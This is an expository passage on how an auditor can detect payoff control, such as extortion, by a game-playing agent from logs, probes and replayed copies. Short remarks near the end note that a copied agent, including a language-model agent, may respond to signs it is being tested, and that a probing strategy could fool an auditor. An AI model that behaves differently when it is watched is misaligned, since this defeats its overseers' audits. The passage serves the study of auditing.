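So far the Extort-2 player has made no mistakes and the log has been accurate. In practice, the player may intend one move and make the other, or misread the co-player's move. The auditor's log may be wrong even if both agents saw every move correctly. If the log is short, the measured probabilities may also differ from the true ones by chance.

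Slips and misreadings weaken the control itself, because they change the behaviour the co-player faces. Bad records and short logs leave the control intact but hide it from the auditor.

### When the player's move slips

Suppose each of the player's moves flips with probability ε, and the player then reacts to the moves that were really made, including its own slips. It now cooperates either because it meant to and didn't slip, or because it meant to defect and slipped:

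new p = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

An error rate ε of 5 percent changes Extort-2's probabilities from (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) to (0.85, 0.50, 0.35, 0.05). The one-equation test, which gives 0 for an exact zero-determinant strategy, now gives −2.55 + 1 + 0.7 − 0.05 + 1 = 0.10. The SSE rises from 0 to about 0.004 and the fitted χ from 2 to 2.14, so a detector with a sensible threshold would still flag this player.

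The shift in the test doesn't depend on which zero-determinant strategy the player uses. The test's four coefficients (−3, 2, 2 and −1) add up to zero, so the ε added to every probability cancels. What remains is

new test value = (1 − 2ε) × old test value + 2ε,

which is 2ε whenever the old value was 0. A player that cooperates at the same rate after every outcome scores 1 before and after.

The damage to the control is larger than these small numbers suggest. Repeating the counting argument from the previous section with the new probabilities gives, for ε = 5 percent,

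sX − 1 = 2(sY − 1) − (1 − 2x),

where x is the share of rounds in which the player cooperates. The co-player influences x, so the payoffs no longer have to fall on a line. A co-player that always cooperates averages 2.1 points to the player's 3.6. One that always defects averages 1.36 to the player's 0.91, and so beats an extortioner that could never have lost to it without slips. A co-player that tosses a coin ends up about 0.2 points below the straight line through those two results.

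Slips by the co-player have no such effect, because the original relation holds against every co-player, including one that slips. These slips can help the auditor by producing outcomes that might otherwise be missing from the log.

An auditor who knows the slip rate ε can recover the intended strategy by subtracting ε from each measured probability and dividing by 1 − 2ε. This correction is useful for judging what the player was designed to do. The uncorrected probabilities are the right ones for judging control, because the slips affect the co-player's outcomes.

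### When the player misreads the co-player

Misreading the other player's moves mixes the player's responses to CC and CD, and likewise its responses to DC and DD. If the player mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability η, then after an actual CC it responds as if to CC with probability μ = 1 − η and as if to CD with probability η. Its overall response rate after CC is therefore μp1 + ηp2. For Extort-2 with η at 5 percent, the four rates become (0.869, 0.519, 0.317, 0.017), the test gives 0.05 and χ is 2.20.

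Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, worked out which payoff relations a player can still enforce under such errors. In their model each player privately sees a good or bad signal about the other's move, and η is the total probability that a given player's signal is wrong. A player's payoff depends on its own move and its signal, because otherwise it could work out the other's real move from its own score. R, S, T and P below therefore stand for expected payoffs, averaged over the errors. To enforce αsX + βsY + γ = 0, the player has to satisfy

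μp1 + ηp2 − 1 = αR + βR + γ  
ηp1 + μp2 − 1 = αS + βT + γ  
μp3 + ηp4 = αT + βS + γ  
ηp3 + μp4 = αP + βP + γ.

These are the error-free equations with the real response rates in place of the intended ones. A player can solve them only if all four probabilities are between 0 and 1, which gets harder as η grows.

In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) proved that, when errors are present, the only memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relationship between the players' payoffs are those that satisfy these equations and those that cooperate at one fixed rate. An auditor therefore doesn't need a separate list of strategies to check for in games with errors.

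Mamiya and Ichinose show that, with observation errors, tit-for-tat enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs only if R + P = T + S. Most payoffs, including 3, 1, 5 and 0, don't meet that condition. With those expected payoffs, tit-for-tat is no longer fair, and which player it favours depends on the co-player's strategy. If 5 percent of moves are misread, it averages 3.1 points against an unconditional cooperator, which averages 2.85, because it sometimes punishes defections that never happened. Against an unconditional defector, it averages 0.95 and the defector averages 1.2.

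### What a controller can still enforce

Equalizers survive moderate errors. Hao and colleagues show that an equalizer with probabilities p1 and p4 fixes the co-player's expected average at

sY = [(1 − p1)(μP − ηS) + p4(μR − ηT)] / [(1 − p1 + p4)(μ − η)].

This is a weighted average of two values, which Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, use to derive the limits of the equalizer's power:

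(μP − ηS)/(μ − η) ≤ sY ≤ (μR − ηT)/(μ − η).

The limits meet when η reaches (R − P)/(T + R − P − S), and beyond that no equalizer exists. The paper also derives the minimum probability of another round needed for any equalizer to work. The table applies the paper's formulas to expected payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, held fixed as the error rate changes. The payoff range is for a game that never ends.

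| Misreading rate η | Averages an equalizer can impose | Lowest workable chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.06 to 2.89 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 1.13 to 2.75 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 1.33 to 2.33 | 0.77 |
| 28.6% or more | none | none |

A controller has to adjust its strategy to stay within these limits. Mamiya and Ichinose give an example with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. Without errors, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3) fixes the co-player's average payoff at 0.5. With 10 percent misreading, (0.8, 0.365, 0.635, 0.2) does the same. The adjusted player responds more sharply to what it sees, which compensates for the misreadings. The formulas for p2 and p3 in the 2021 paper are the ones to use when programming this adjustment, because Hao and colleagues' printed formula for p3 does not satisfy their own four equations. With no errors, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2 for the equalizer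 (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

This kind of noise restricts extortion more, and Hao and colleagues conclude that it makes "strong" extortion, in which the extortioner never scores below its co-player, impossible. An extortioner's line has to pass through the mutual-defection payoff, which makes the right side of the fourth equation zero. When η is above zero, p3 and p4 must then both be zero. The player must never cooperate after mutual defection, and since it can't reliably tell DD from DC, it must never cooperate after any defection of its own. That makes the left side of the third equation zero, but extortion needs the right side to be positive.

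The extortioner can keep its factor if it gives up that guarantee. Hao and colleagues call the result weak extortion:

sX − (P + Δ) = χ[sY − (P + Δ)],

where Δ is the amount by which the player raises the baseline. Every extra point for the co-player still brings the player χ extra points, but below the baseline the co-player comes out ahead. The noisier the game, the larger the smallest workable Δ. Some mild factors disappear altogether: in one low-noise example with realized payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, no Δ works for any χ below 1.78.

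With 5 percent misreading and expected payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lowest baseline the equations allow for Extort-2 is 4/3. The strategy (0.929, 0.497, 0.370, 0) has this baseline and enforces a factor of exactly 2. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the player averages 3.42 points and the co-player 2.38. Against one that always defects, the player averages 0.96 and the co-player 1.15.

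An auditor with an accurate log would measure this player's response rates as (0.907, 0.519, 0.352, 0.019). The one-equation test gives 0, with a crossing point of 4/3, so it correctly identifies the control. The extortion fit assumes a crossing point of 1 and returns a χ of 1.73 instead of 2. In noisy settings, an auditor should therefore estimate both the crossing point and χ. An unadjusted Extort-2 and an adjusted one have nearly the same response rates, but only the adjusted one still enforces an exact line.

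### When the record is wrong

A wrong entry in the log distorts the estimates in two ways. It changes the apparent response to the previous round, and it causes the next round's response to be counted under the wrong outcome. The second effect depends on how often each outcome occurs, and therefore on the co-player.

Suppose 5 percent of each agent's moves are flipped in the auditor's record, while the agents see every move correctly. Against a co-player that chooses each move by coin toss, Extort-2 then appears to play (0.79, 0.48, 0.35, 0.08). The table compares this case with the errors described earlier.

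| Error, at a rate of 5% | Test value | SSE | χ | Does the player still enforce its line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| The player's moves slip | 0.10 | 0.004 | 2.14 | no |
| The player misreads the co-player | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 2.20 | no |
| The auditor's record is wrong | 0.21 | 0.011 | 2.71 | yes |

The record errors produce the worst readings although the control is perfect.

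Recording errors distort estimates most for rare outcomes. If the co-player really defects in only 5 percent of rounds, half of its recorded defections are misrecorded cooperation. The measured p4 is then about 0.25 instead of 0, which alone pushes the SSE above 0.06. An auditor might therefore clear a real extortioner because of recorded outcomes that mostly did not occur.

If the log also contains payoffs from a separate source, the auditor can check the moves against them. In this game each pair of payoffs belongs to only one outcome, so a recorded CC with payoffs of 5 and 0 must contain an error. The auditor can use the rate of mismatches to correct the counts of consecutive rounds before calculating any probabilities.

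### How long the log has to be

Even a perfect record gives only estimates. If an outcome occurs n times, the standard error of the measured response (the typical size of its chance error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The one-equation test multiplies the four responses by −3, 2, 2 and −1, so its standard error is

√[9p1(1 − p1)/n1 + 4p2(1 − p2)/n2 + 4p3(1 − p3)/n3 + p4(1 − p4)/n4].

For Extort-2 with n visits to each outcome, the standard error simplifies to 5/(3√n). The 0.10 shift caused by a 5 percent slip rate is two standard errors from zero only once the standard error falls to 0.05, which takes about 1,100 visits to each of the four outcomes.

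Errors in p1 matter most because its coefficient is the largest. The number of rounds needed depends on how often each outcome occurs against the co-player. For Extort-2, reaching the same precision would take about 5,400 rounds against a co-player that chooses each move by coin toss. The log would need to be much longer if the co-player rarely defected.

In the 20-round log from the previous section, the test gives −0.85. The standard error computed from the true probabilities is 0.87, so the result is about one standard error from zero. But an auditor doesn't know the true probabilities, and using the measured ones gives a standard error of only 0.50. The player cooperated after both of the CC rounds that were followed by another round, so the measured p1 is exactly 1 and the formula assigns it no uncertainty. With so few observations, an auditor should first move the estimates away from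 0 and 1, for instance by adding one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to each count.

The data archive for *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* contains noisy matches, but the paper does not analyse them, so it reports no measured error rates for the detector in noisy play.

### Putting the burden of proof on control

A report of control needs positive evidence that the player's true value is close to 0. Failing to reject the hypothesis that it is 0 isn't enough, because a test on a short log rarely rejects anything, and auditors who relied on it would find more controllers when they collected less evidence. For example, a player that tosses a coin every round has a true value of 1, but with five visits to each outcome, the standard error is about 0.95. About four times in five, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level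 would fail to reject the hypothesis that this player is using a zero-determinant strategy.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the player is not close to control, and rejects it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The auditor chooses a tolerance in advance, say 0.15 either side of zero, and calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the test value. The auditor reports near-control only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance. If the true value lies outside the tolerance, the chance of reporting near-control is at most about 5 percent.

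With 300 visits to each outcome, Extort-2's interval would be wider than the tolerance, so no result could pass. With 1,100 visits, a genuine Extort-2 would pass about 82 percent of the time, while a player with a 5 percent slip rate, whose true value is 0.10, would pass about a quarter of the time. The auditor could widen the tolerance or collect more data, but should make either choice before looking at the result.

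The tolerance should apply to payoffs. For example, a player with the strategy (0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01) repeats its own last move 99 percent of the time, whatever the co-player does. Its test value is only 0.02, because the strategy is very close to the degenerate one that repeats its opening move forever, yet the payoffs vary widely with the co-player's strategy. If the co-player copies the player's last move, both average about 2. If the co-player does the opposite of that move, both average about 2.5. If the co-player always cooperates, it averages 1.5 and the player averages 4.

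A better equivalence test would therefore measure the width of the payoff region. The auditor can generate many sets of four probabilities that are compatible with the counts, calculate the payoff region for each, and report control only if nearly all of these regions are narrow. The auditor can define "narrow" in points, for example as "no co-player can move the result more than 0.1 points off the line".

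### Watching while play continues

An auditor may want to raise an alarm before the interaction ends. Recalculating an ordinary 5 percent test after every round doesn't work, because over an unlimited run it will almost certainly raise a false alarm. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequential test that avoids this problem. The paper studies cooperation. Players agree on how often each will use each move, watch one another's moves, and switch permanently to punishment if the evidence of a deviation becomes strong enough. The paper compares this with financial auditing and anti-doping tests, which also look for patterns that honest behaviour would rarely produce.

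The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Before each round, it predicts the agent's next move from its past frequencies:

predicted probability of a move = (times used so far + 1) / (rounds so far + number of possible moves).

After each round, the auditor multiplies the score by the predicted probability of the move that occurred, divided by its agreed probability. If the agent keeps to the agreement, the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 1/γ is then at most γ, no matter when the auditor stops watching. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold is 20. For N agents watched together, Capitaine and colleagues raise the threshold to N/γ, so ten agents need a threshold of 200.

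Suppose an agent has agreed to cooperate in 90 percent of rounds but cooperates in only 70 percent. Each round adds about 0.15 on average to the logarithm of the score, apart from a small reduction for having to learn the agent's frequencies. The score typically reaches 20 after about 30 rounds.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that the expected detection time is finite for any deviation of at least a chosen size d, here the 20-point difference in cooperation rates. Their upper bound is 10 ln(1/γ)/d² plus a term that grows as 1/d⁵. The first term alone is about 750 rounds in this example, so the bound is guaranteed to hold but is a poor estimate of the actual delay.

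### When the agent changes partway through

The detection guarantee covers only agents that deviate in the same way from the start. A long record of good behavior makes a later change slower to detect. If the agent above cooperates at the agreed 90 percent for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 70 percent, the score typically takes about 200 more rounds to reach 20, compared with 30 for an agent that cooperates at 70 percent from the start. The false-alarm guarantee still holds.

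To deal with such changes, Capitaine and colleagues also propose testing in batches of fixed length. At the end of each batch, the test compares the frequencies in that batch with the agreed ones, then discards that batch's data. This limits what any deviating agent can gain, including one that adapts to the test, but it removes the lifetime limit on false alarms. If each batch has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest agent will more likely than not have triggered one after 69 batches. They prove that a false alarm eventually becomes certain unless the agreed play is completely predictable. The batches in their formal guarantee are also very long. For two players with two moves each and an error allowance of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.1 million rounds per batch.

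Changes of behaviour also mislead an auditor who analyses a finished log, because the pooled counts correspond to a strategy the player never used. Suppose a player uses win-stay, lose-shift for a quarter of its visits to each outcome and always cooperates for the rest. Those strategies score −3 and 1 on the one-equation test, but the pooled responses, (1, 0.75, 0.75, 1), score exactly 0. Splitting the log into periods would expose the change, although an estimate from a quarter of the visits has twice the standard error.

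### Adapting the sequential test to payoff control

Capitaine and colleagues test whether an agent has departed from agreed play. Their method would need several changes to detect payoff control.

The agreement in their paper specifies how often an agent uses each move, regardless of what happened before. Control depends on how the player responds to the previous round, so the test would need separate predictions after CC, CD, DC and DD. It would also have to allow for slips. Exact Extort-2 never cooperates after mutual defection, so a single cooperation there, or a single false log entry showing one, would make the test divide by zero and reject the strategy at once. For a player that slips 5 percent of the time, testing against cooperation probabilities of (0.85, 0.50, 0.35, 0.05) would avoid this.

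Testing for departures from Extort-2 can show only that a player is not following it. A lack of alarms does not establish that the player is following it, just as a failure to reject does not establish the hypothesis in an ordinary test. To collect evidence for control, the auditor has to test the hypothesis that the player is not exerting control. Because that hypothesis covers a huge range of strategies, the auditor would divide the probability that the running predictions gave to the whole sequence of responses by the highest probability that any non-controlling memory-one strategy could have given it. If the player uses one of those strategies, this score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor would again need a tolerance for the width of the payoff region, because some non-controlling strategies are arbitrarily close to controlling ones.

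Payoffs could provide a more direct test where the log contains them. Capitaine and colleagues suggest extending their batch method to observed payoffs but leave this for future work. A test for control would need to check that the payoffs stay near one line while the co-player's behaviour varies and the player's strategy stays the same. The variation matters because a single co-player with steady habits can produce a stable pair of averages against almost anyone.

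## A log that never shows how the agent would respond

More rounds and better records reduce the errors described so far, but they don't show how an agent would respond to an outcome that never occurs. Suppose two players each meet a co-player that always cooperates. One uses Extort-2, (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), and the other uses (8/9, 1, 1/3, 1). Only CC and DC occur in these matches, and the two strategies respond identically to those outcomes. Both players cooperate in three-quarters of rounds and average 3.5 points per round, while their co-players average 2.25.

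If the two players open with the same move, every possible sequence of moves is equally likely under either strategy, so a longer log would not help distinguish them.

Against a co-player that always defects, however, they behave in opposite ways. Extort-2 soon stops cooperating, and both agents average 1 point per round. The other player cooperates every round, so it earns 0 points per round and the defector earns 5.

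The second strategy also passes the one-equation test, so it is a zero-determinant strategy. It enforces 11sX + 14sY = 70, a line on which the player earns less as the co-player earns more. This line crosses Extort-2's where the co-player averages 2.25, which is the most any co-player can earn against Extort-2 and the least any can earn against the second strategy. An auditor therefore can't tell from the log whether the cooperating co-player is earning the most or the least it could against the player.

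Mirani and McAvoy call a strategy "exploiting" if the player using it is ahead once the co-player has found its most profitable reply, and "exploitable" if the co-player is ahead. Extort-2 is exploiting and (8/9, 1, 1/3, 1) is exploitable, so a single log can fit both an exploiting strategy and an exploitable one.

### Three kinds of missing information

The log above lacks the player's responses to outcomes that never occurred. These are p2 and p4, the responses to a defecting co-player.

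A log of one match also leaves out how the player treats other co-players, even if all four outcomes occur many times. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) built an "information player" that tries to identify copies of itself in a population. It cooperates with the copies and chooses a different strategy for everyone else, which depends on how common the copies are. It often cooperates with the others while copies are in the minority, then starts defecting against all of them at the same time once copies are in the majority. In the log of a single match, this switch would look like a sudden change of behaviour for no visible reason.

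The log also doesn't show the player's internal state, which may include a count of past defections or instructions for a situation that hasn't come up. Two agents with different instructions can make the same moves as long as that situation doesn't arise.

### When four probabilities can replace a long memory

Earlier sections relied on Press and Dyson's result that a co-player gains nothing by remembering more than one round if the player has a memory-one strategy. Their proof replaces the long-memory co-player with a simpler one.

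We can sort the co-player's decisions into four groups by the outcome of the previous round. Within each group, we average the co-player's probability of cooperating over all the longer histories that led to that outcome, weighting each history by how often it occurs in this match. The four averages form a memory-one strategy. Because the player looks only at the previous round, replacing the co-player with this strategy doesn't change how often one outcome follows another, so both average payoffs stay the same. To the player, the rest of the co-player's memory acts only as a source of randomness.

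Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, state the result for longer memories. Against a fixed strategy that remembers n rounds, a co-player that also remembers n rounds can get any payoff that a more complex co-player could. They note that Levínský and colleagues extended the result in 2020 to games with discounting and games whose state changes.

With this result, an auditor can work out a memory-one player's payoff region from four probabilities. If the player has a longer memory, the four measured probabilities are averages whose weights come from one match, so they may not apply to another match.

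For example, suppose a player defects only after its co-player has defected twice in a row. Against a co-player that cooperates at random with probability c, its measured response rates are

(1, 1/(2 − c), 1, 0).

The second rate is 0.67 if the co-player tosses a coin, 0.91 if it cooperates 90 percent of the time and 0.53 if it cooperates 10 percent of the time. The player follows the same rule in all three matches.

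An auditor who measured (1, 2/3, 1, 0) against the coin-tosser would predict that a co-player alternating between cooperation and defection averages 3.5 points. It averages 4, because it never defects twice in a row, so the player never retaliates. If both agents remember more than one round, the four rates may not even reproduce the match in which the auditor measured them.

Longer memory is likely to matter more when an agent has many co-players. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) report that limited memory puts memory-one strategies at a disadvantage in such settings, and that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform them.

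### Bounds on what the co-player could have earned

The earlier procedure of trying every value for a missing response also puts bounds on payoffs. Against a constant defector, a memory-one player's long-run cooperation rate is

p4 / (1 − p2 + p4),

and the defector averages 1 point plus four times that rate. With p2 and p4 free to take any value from 0 to 1, the defector's average can be anything from 1 to 5. That was already the possible range before the auditor saw any data, so the match with the cooperator gave no information about what a defector would earn.

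Extra assumptions can narrow the range. The table uses p1 = 8/9 and p3 = 1/3, as measured in the match with the cooperator.

| Assumption about the player | Possible average for a constant defector |
|---|---|
| Memory-one, nothing more | 1 to 5 |
| It uses a zero-determinant strategy | 1 to 5 |
| It is never more likely to cooperate after the co-player defects than after the co-player cooperates | 1 to 4 |
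| Both of the above | 1 to 3 |
| It never cooperates after mutual defection, and sometimes defects after CD | 1 |

The zero-determinant assumption alone does not help, because both strategies at the start of this section satisfy it, yet one gives the defector a payoff of 1 and the other gives 5.

The third assumption, p2 ≤ p1 and p4 ≤ p3, is that the player cooperates with a defector no more often than with a cooperator. In the log, the player cooperates with a cooperator three-quarters of the time, which gives the upper limit of 4. Many retaliating strategies meet this condition, but win-stay, lose-shift does not, because it cooperates after DD and defects after DC. An auditor would need a reason to exclude such strategies.

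The last assumption fixes the defector's average but doesn't establish extortion. With p4 = 0, the player enforces an exact line only if p2 is 1/2, and the log has no data on p2.

The log can sometimes refute an auditor's assumption, such as that the player ignores its own last move and responds only to the co-player's. If that were true, p1 and p3 would be equal, but the measured values are 8/9 and 1/3.

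### Inferring strategies from recorded play

Experimental economists have a similar problem when people play repeated games in a laboratory, because they see the moves but not the strategies behind them. They often use strategy frequency estimation, in which they list candidate strategies, such as always defecting and tit-for-tat, and assume that each subject uses one of them with occasional mistakes. They then estimate the mistake rate and the share of subjects using each strategy by choosing the values that make the recorded moves most probable.

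This method estimates how common each strategy is in a group, provided the list includes the strategies people use. It can't separate strategies that give the same probabilities of cooperating in every situation in the data. If the list contained Extort-2 and (8/9, 1, 1/3, 1), and every co-player had always cooperated, any division of the subjects between the two would fit equally well. If the list contained only Extort-2, the method would assign all these subjects to it, and the result would look certain only because the list left out the other strategy.

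Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over possible strategies and update it with the data. Suppose the auditor starts by treating all values of p2 and p4 as equally likely. After any number of rounds with the cooperator, the distribution for p2 and p4 is unchanged. The expected payoff for a constant defector is 3 points, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.4 to 4.6. These numbers come entirely from the starting assumption, not from the data.

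Hidden-state models allow for a longer memory. They assume that the player moves between states the auditor can't see, such as "cooperating" and "punishing", and that each state has its own probabilities for the next move. Fitting such a model can reveal a punishment phase lasting several rounds, which four response rates would average together with other rounds. The auditor has to choose or estimate the number of states, and can't detect a state that the player never entered.

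In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested how well behaviour reveals an agent's instructions. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a grid world. Each character combined one of four motivations, such as gaining wealth or staying safe, with one of nine belief systems, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". They trained classifiers to infer both from about 1.2 million recorded steps in 10,338 episodes.

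The classifiers identified the motivation in 98 to 100 percent of cases. The best classifier identified the belief system 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Starace and Soule attribute the gap to the fact that several beliefs can lead to the same act. For example, one agent may help another out of altruism or because it expects a favour in return.

Part of the gap may instead arise because the model didn't always act out its instructions, and no classifier could recover an instruction that had no effect on behaviour. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule attribute this to the model's safety training. The trained classifiers also did worse when a different language model played the characters, so an auditor couldn't assume that a method tested on one model would work on another.

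### Combining logs from several co-players

If the same player has met several co-players, one log may show responses that another lacks. Playing against a cooperator reveals p1 and p3, and playing against a defector reveals p4. The defector's log gives little information about p2, because even if Extort-2 opens with cooperation, an average of only two CD rounds occur before mutual defection becomes permanent.

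The auditor can also plot the average payoffs from each match. Two different points always lie on a line, so a test needs at least three. The table adds a third strategy, (8/9, 0, 1/3, 0), which never cooperates after the co-player defects and does not enforce a line. Each cell gives the co-player's average payoff first and the player's second.

| Player's strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against an alternator |
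|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 2.25, 3.5 | 1, 1 | 1.77, 2.54 |
| (8/9, 0, 1/3, 0) | 2.25, 3.5 | 1, 1 | 1.17, 2.83 |
| (8/9, 1, 1/3, 1) | 2.25, 3.5 | 5, 0 | 3.78, 1.56 |

The first two strategies have the same averages against the cooperator and the defector, but different averages against the alternator. The alternator's result against the second strategy is 1.5 points above the line through the other two results, so the player using that strategy can't be enforcing the line.

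The co-players also need to behave quite differently from one another. Suppose a player using (8/9, 0, 1/3, 0) faces three co-players that cooperate at random in 100, 90 and 80 percent of rounds. The middle result is only about 0.05 points from the line through the other two. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in a thousand rounds, so an auditor might conclude that the player enforces a line when it doesn't.

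Even three widely spaced points on a line do not prove control, because an untested co-player might produce a point off the line. The points are stronger evidence if the player's response rates also agree across matches. For example, a memory-one player should respond to CC the same way whoever the co-player is. Matches against a constant cooperator and a constant defector can't test this because they never produce the same outcome, but adding a co-player that uses both moves makes the comparison possible.

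An auditor who combines logs from different matches assumes that the player treats every co-player alike. The selective extortioners in the tournament treated co-players differently, as does the information player built by Lee and colleagues. Comparing the matches first can expose such players, but the auditor still has to assume that the player would treat a new co-player like one of the old ones.

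### Waiting for mistakes

If a cooperative co-player occasionally defects by accident, the log will show the missing responses without a planned test. For example, if the co-player defects by mistake in 1 percent of 10,000 rounds against Extort-2, the log will contain about 74 cases of CD and 26 of DD.

That is enough to distinguish the two strategies introduced at the start of this section. After CD, (8/9, 1, 1/3, 1) always cooperates and Extort-2 defects half the time, so ten CD rounds would almost certainly reveal the difference. It would take about 1,350 rounds of play to collect those ten.

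Estimating the missing probabilities takes longer. With 74 CD rounds, the 95 percent margin of error for p2 is about 0.11. If the player never cooperates after any of the 26 DD rounds, p4 could still be as high as about 0.11. A constant defector's average could then be from 1 to about 1.9 points. This range is far narrower than 1 to 5, but getting it took 10,000 rounds, and it would still not show that the player enforces an exact line.

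The method also assumes that the player responds to a mistake as it would to a deliberate defection. If the agents can exchange messages, the co-player may apologise for a mistake and the player may forgive it. The log would then show how the player treats accidents, but the player might respond more harshly to a deliberate defection.

### Probing on purpose

The co-player can choose moves that fill the gaps in the log instead of waiting for mistakes. The information player does this for its first ten rounds with each new opponent, ignoring its own score and picking the move that should reveal the most about the opponent's four probabilities. It keeps updating its estimates in later rounds.

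Lee and colleagues measured how well these rounds separated copies of the information player from other strategies when 5 percent of moves flipped at random. Ten rounds were enough to identify constant cooperators and constant defectors perfectly. A generous zero-determinant strategy was the hardest to recognise. The information player detected it 98 percent of the time but mistook 10 percent of its own copies for outsiders.

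An auditor looking for control would need more than ten rounds of data. Ten rounds include only two or three responses to each outcome on average, which may be enough to tell a copy from an outsider but allows only very rough estimates of the probabilities.

Longer probing can lose the co-player many points. If it tosses a coin in every round against Extort-2, all four outcomes occur regularly, but it averages 1.74 points instead of the 2.25 it would earn by cooperating. Over the 5,400 rounds needed for the precise test in the previous section, it would lose about 2,800 points. Some players also cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever, so a single probe ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

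Settled behaviour creates a similar problem in games with many players. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing*, study players who each choose a number in every round, such as how much a household changes its electricity use. Player i's next choice is

αi + Σ gij xj,

where αi is what it would choose if the others had no effect on it, xj is player j's last choice, and gij measures how strongly j affects i. The auditor sees the choices and wants to recover the g values.

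If the agents' choices stop changing, the log stops providing new information. Suppose household A settles at 2 and household B settles at 3. A might be ignoring B, with α = 2 and g = 0, or following it, with α = 0.5 and g = 0.5. A temporary rebate that moves B to 4 would distinguish the two cases, because A would stay at 2 if it is ignoring B and move to 2.5 if it is following B.

Xin and colleagues add random nudges of this kind and shrink them over time. They prove that the auditor can recover every g value exactly after a finite number of rounds if three conditions hold: play would settle without the nudges, the nudges reach the whole network directly or through other players, and the players make no random errors. Play still converges to the same equilibrium.

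With random errors, the method can still find which links exist, and its estimates of their strength approach the true values. In a simulation with six players and 11 real links, ordinary least squares reported 27, because it gave small non-zero values to many links that did not exist. An estimator that penalises weak links found the correct 11. The simulation was a favourable case because it nudged all six players directly.

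The nudges also shrink very slowly. For six players with random errors, the conditions of the proof require the nudges to still be about three-quarters of their original size after a million rounds. In a real market or power network, this would be a lasting disturbance that someone would have to pay for.

A large gij shows only that j's choices affect i, so the method detects influence rather than control. The proof also assumes that all players keep following the same simple formula. An extortionate player uses a different kind of rule to react to the others' moves, so the auditor would have to probe its responses separately.

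### Running the agent again

An auditor with a copy of the agent can test it offline without any loss to the original co-player. The number of test co-players needed depends on what the auditor can assume about the agent's memory.

The work of Levínský and colleagues, as Lesigang and colleagues describe it, implies that some co-player that always responds the same way to the same remembered history does as well as any other. Against a memory-one player, there are only 16 such co-players. The highest and lowest average payoffs among them are the highest and lowest that any co-player could get. If the player can remember two rounds, there are 65,536.

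The task is easier if the player responds only to the co-player's moves, not its own. For a player that looks back three moves, 256 test co-players are enough. Lesigang and colleagues reduce this to 16 for additive games, in which each agent's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own move and a part that depends on the other agent's. If the player looks back only one move in an additive game, two test co-players are enough: one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

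Suppose that in an additive game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 3. A player always cooperates after its co-player cooperates, and cooperates two-thirds of the time after its co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates averages 3 − 1 = 2 points, and one that always defects averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. These are the highest and lowest possible averages, so every co-player averages 2 and the player is an equalizer. Two tests are enough here because we assume the player responds only to the co-player's last move. If the player also counted past defections, a third co-player might get a different average.

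The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 aren't additive, and Extort-2 responds to its own moves as well as the co-player's. So an auditor testing Extort-2 would need the 16 co-players, with matches long enough to measure each average accurately.

The copy also has to be in the same condition as the original, which is harder to ensure with language-model agents. The copy may also respond to signs that it is being tested.

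This could happen even without any intention to deceive. The information player, for example, recognises copies of itself by checking whether they make the moves it would have made, which in the opening rounds are the most informative probes. An auditor who used the same probing rule would make the same moves, so the information player would probably mistake the auditor for a copy and cooperate, even if it was defecting against everyone else.

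To make the test resemble the original match, an auditor can have the test co-player follow the logged behaviour for a while and then deviate at a random time. If the copy's responses before the deviation differ from the log, something about the agent or its situation has changed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the auditor can check only the responses that the log contains. A copy could reproduce Extort-2's responses to CC and DC and still respond differently from the original when the test co-player defects.

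## An agent that learns to enforce equal payoffs in a changing environment

In the earlier sections, the payoffs stayed the same from round to round. In many interactions they change, often because of what the agents do. For example, if two fishing fleets overfish this year, both will have less to catch next year. Game theorists model this as a stochastic game, in which every round takes place in one of several states. The state and the agents' moves determine the rewards and, sometimes with some chance involved, the next state. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with one state.

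McAvoy and colleagues extended zero-determinant strategies to stochastic games and built an agent that learns them from experience.

### The coin game

One of their examples has a blue agent, a red agent and a coin that is alternately blue and red. Taking a coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent cooperates by reaching only for coins of its own colour and defects by reaching for every coin. If both agents reach for a coin, each has an equal chance of getting it.

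Two cooperators average 0.5 points per round and two defectors average 0. If only one defects, it averages 0.75 and the cooperator averages −0.25. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma over a pair of rounds, although neither round is one by itself.

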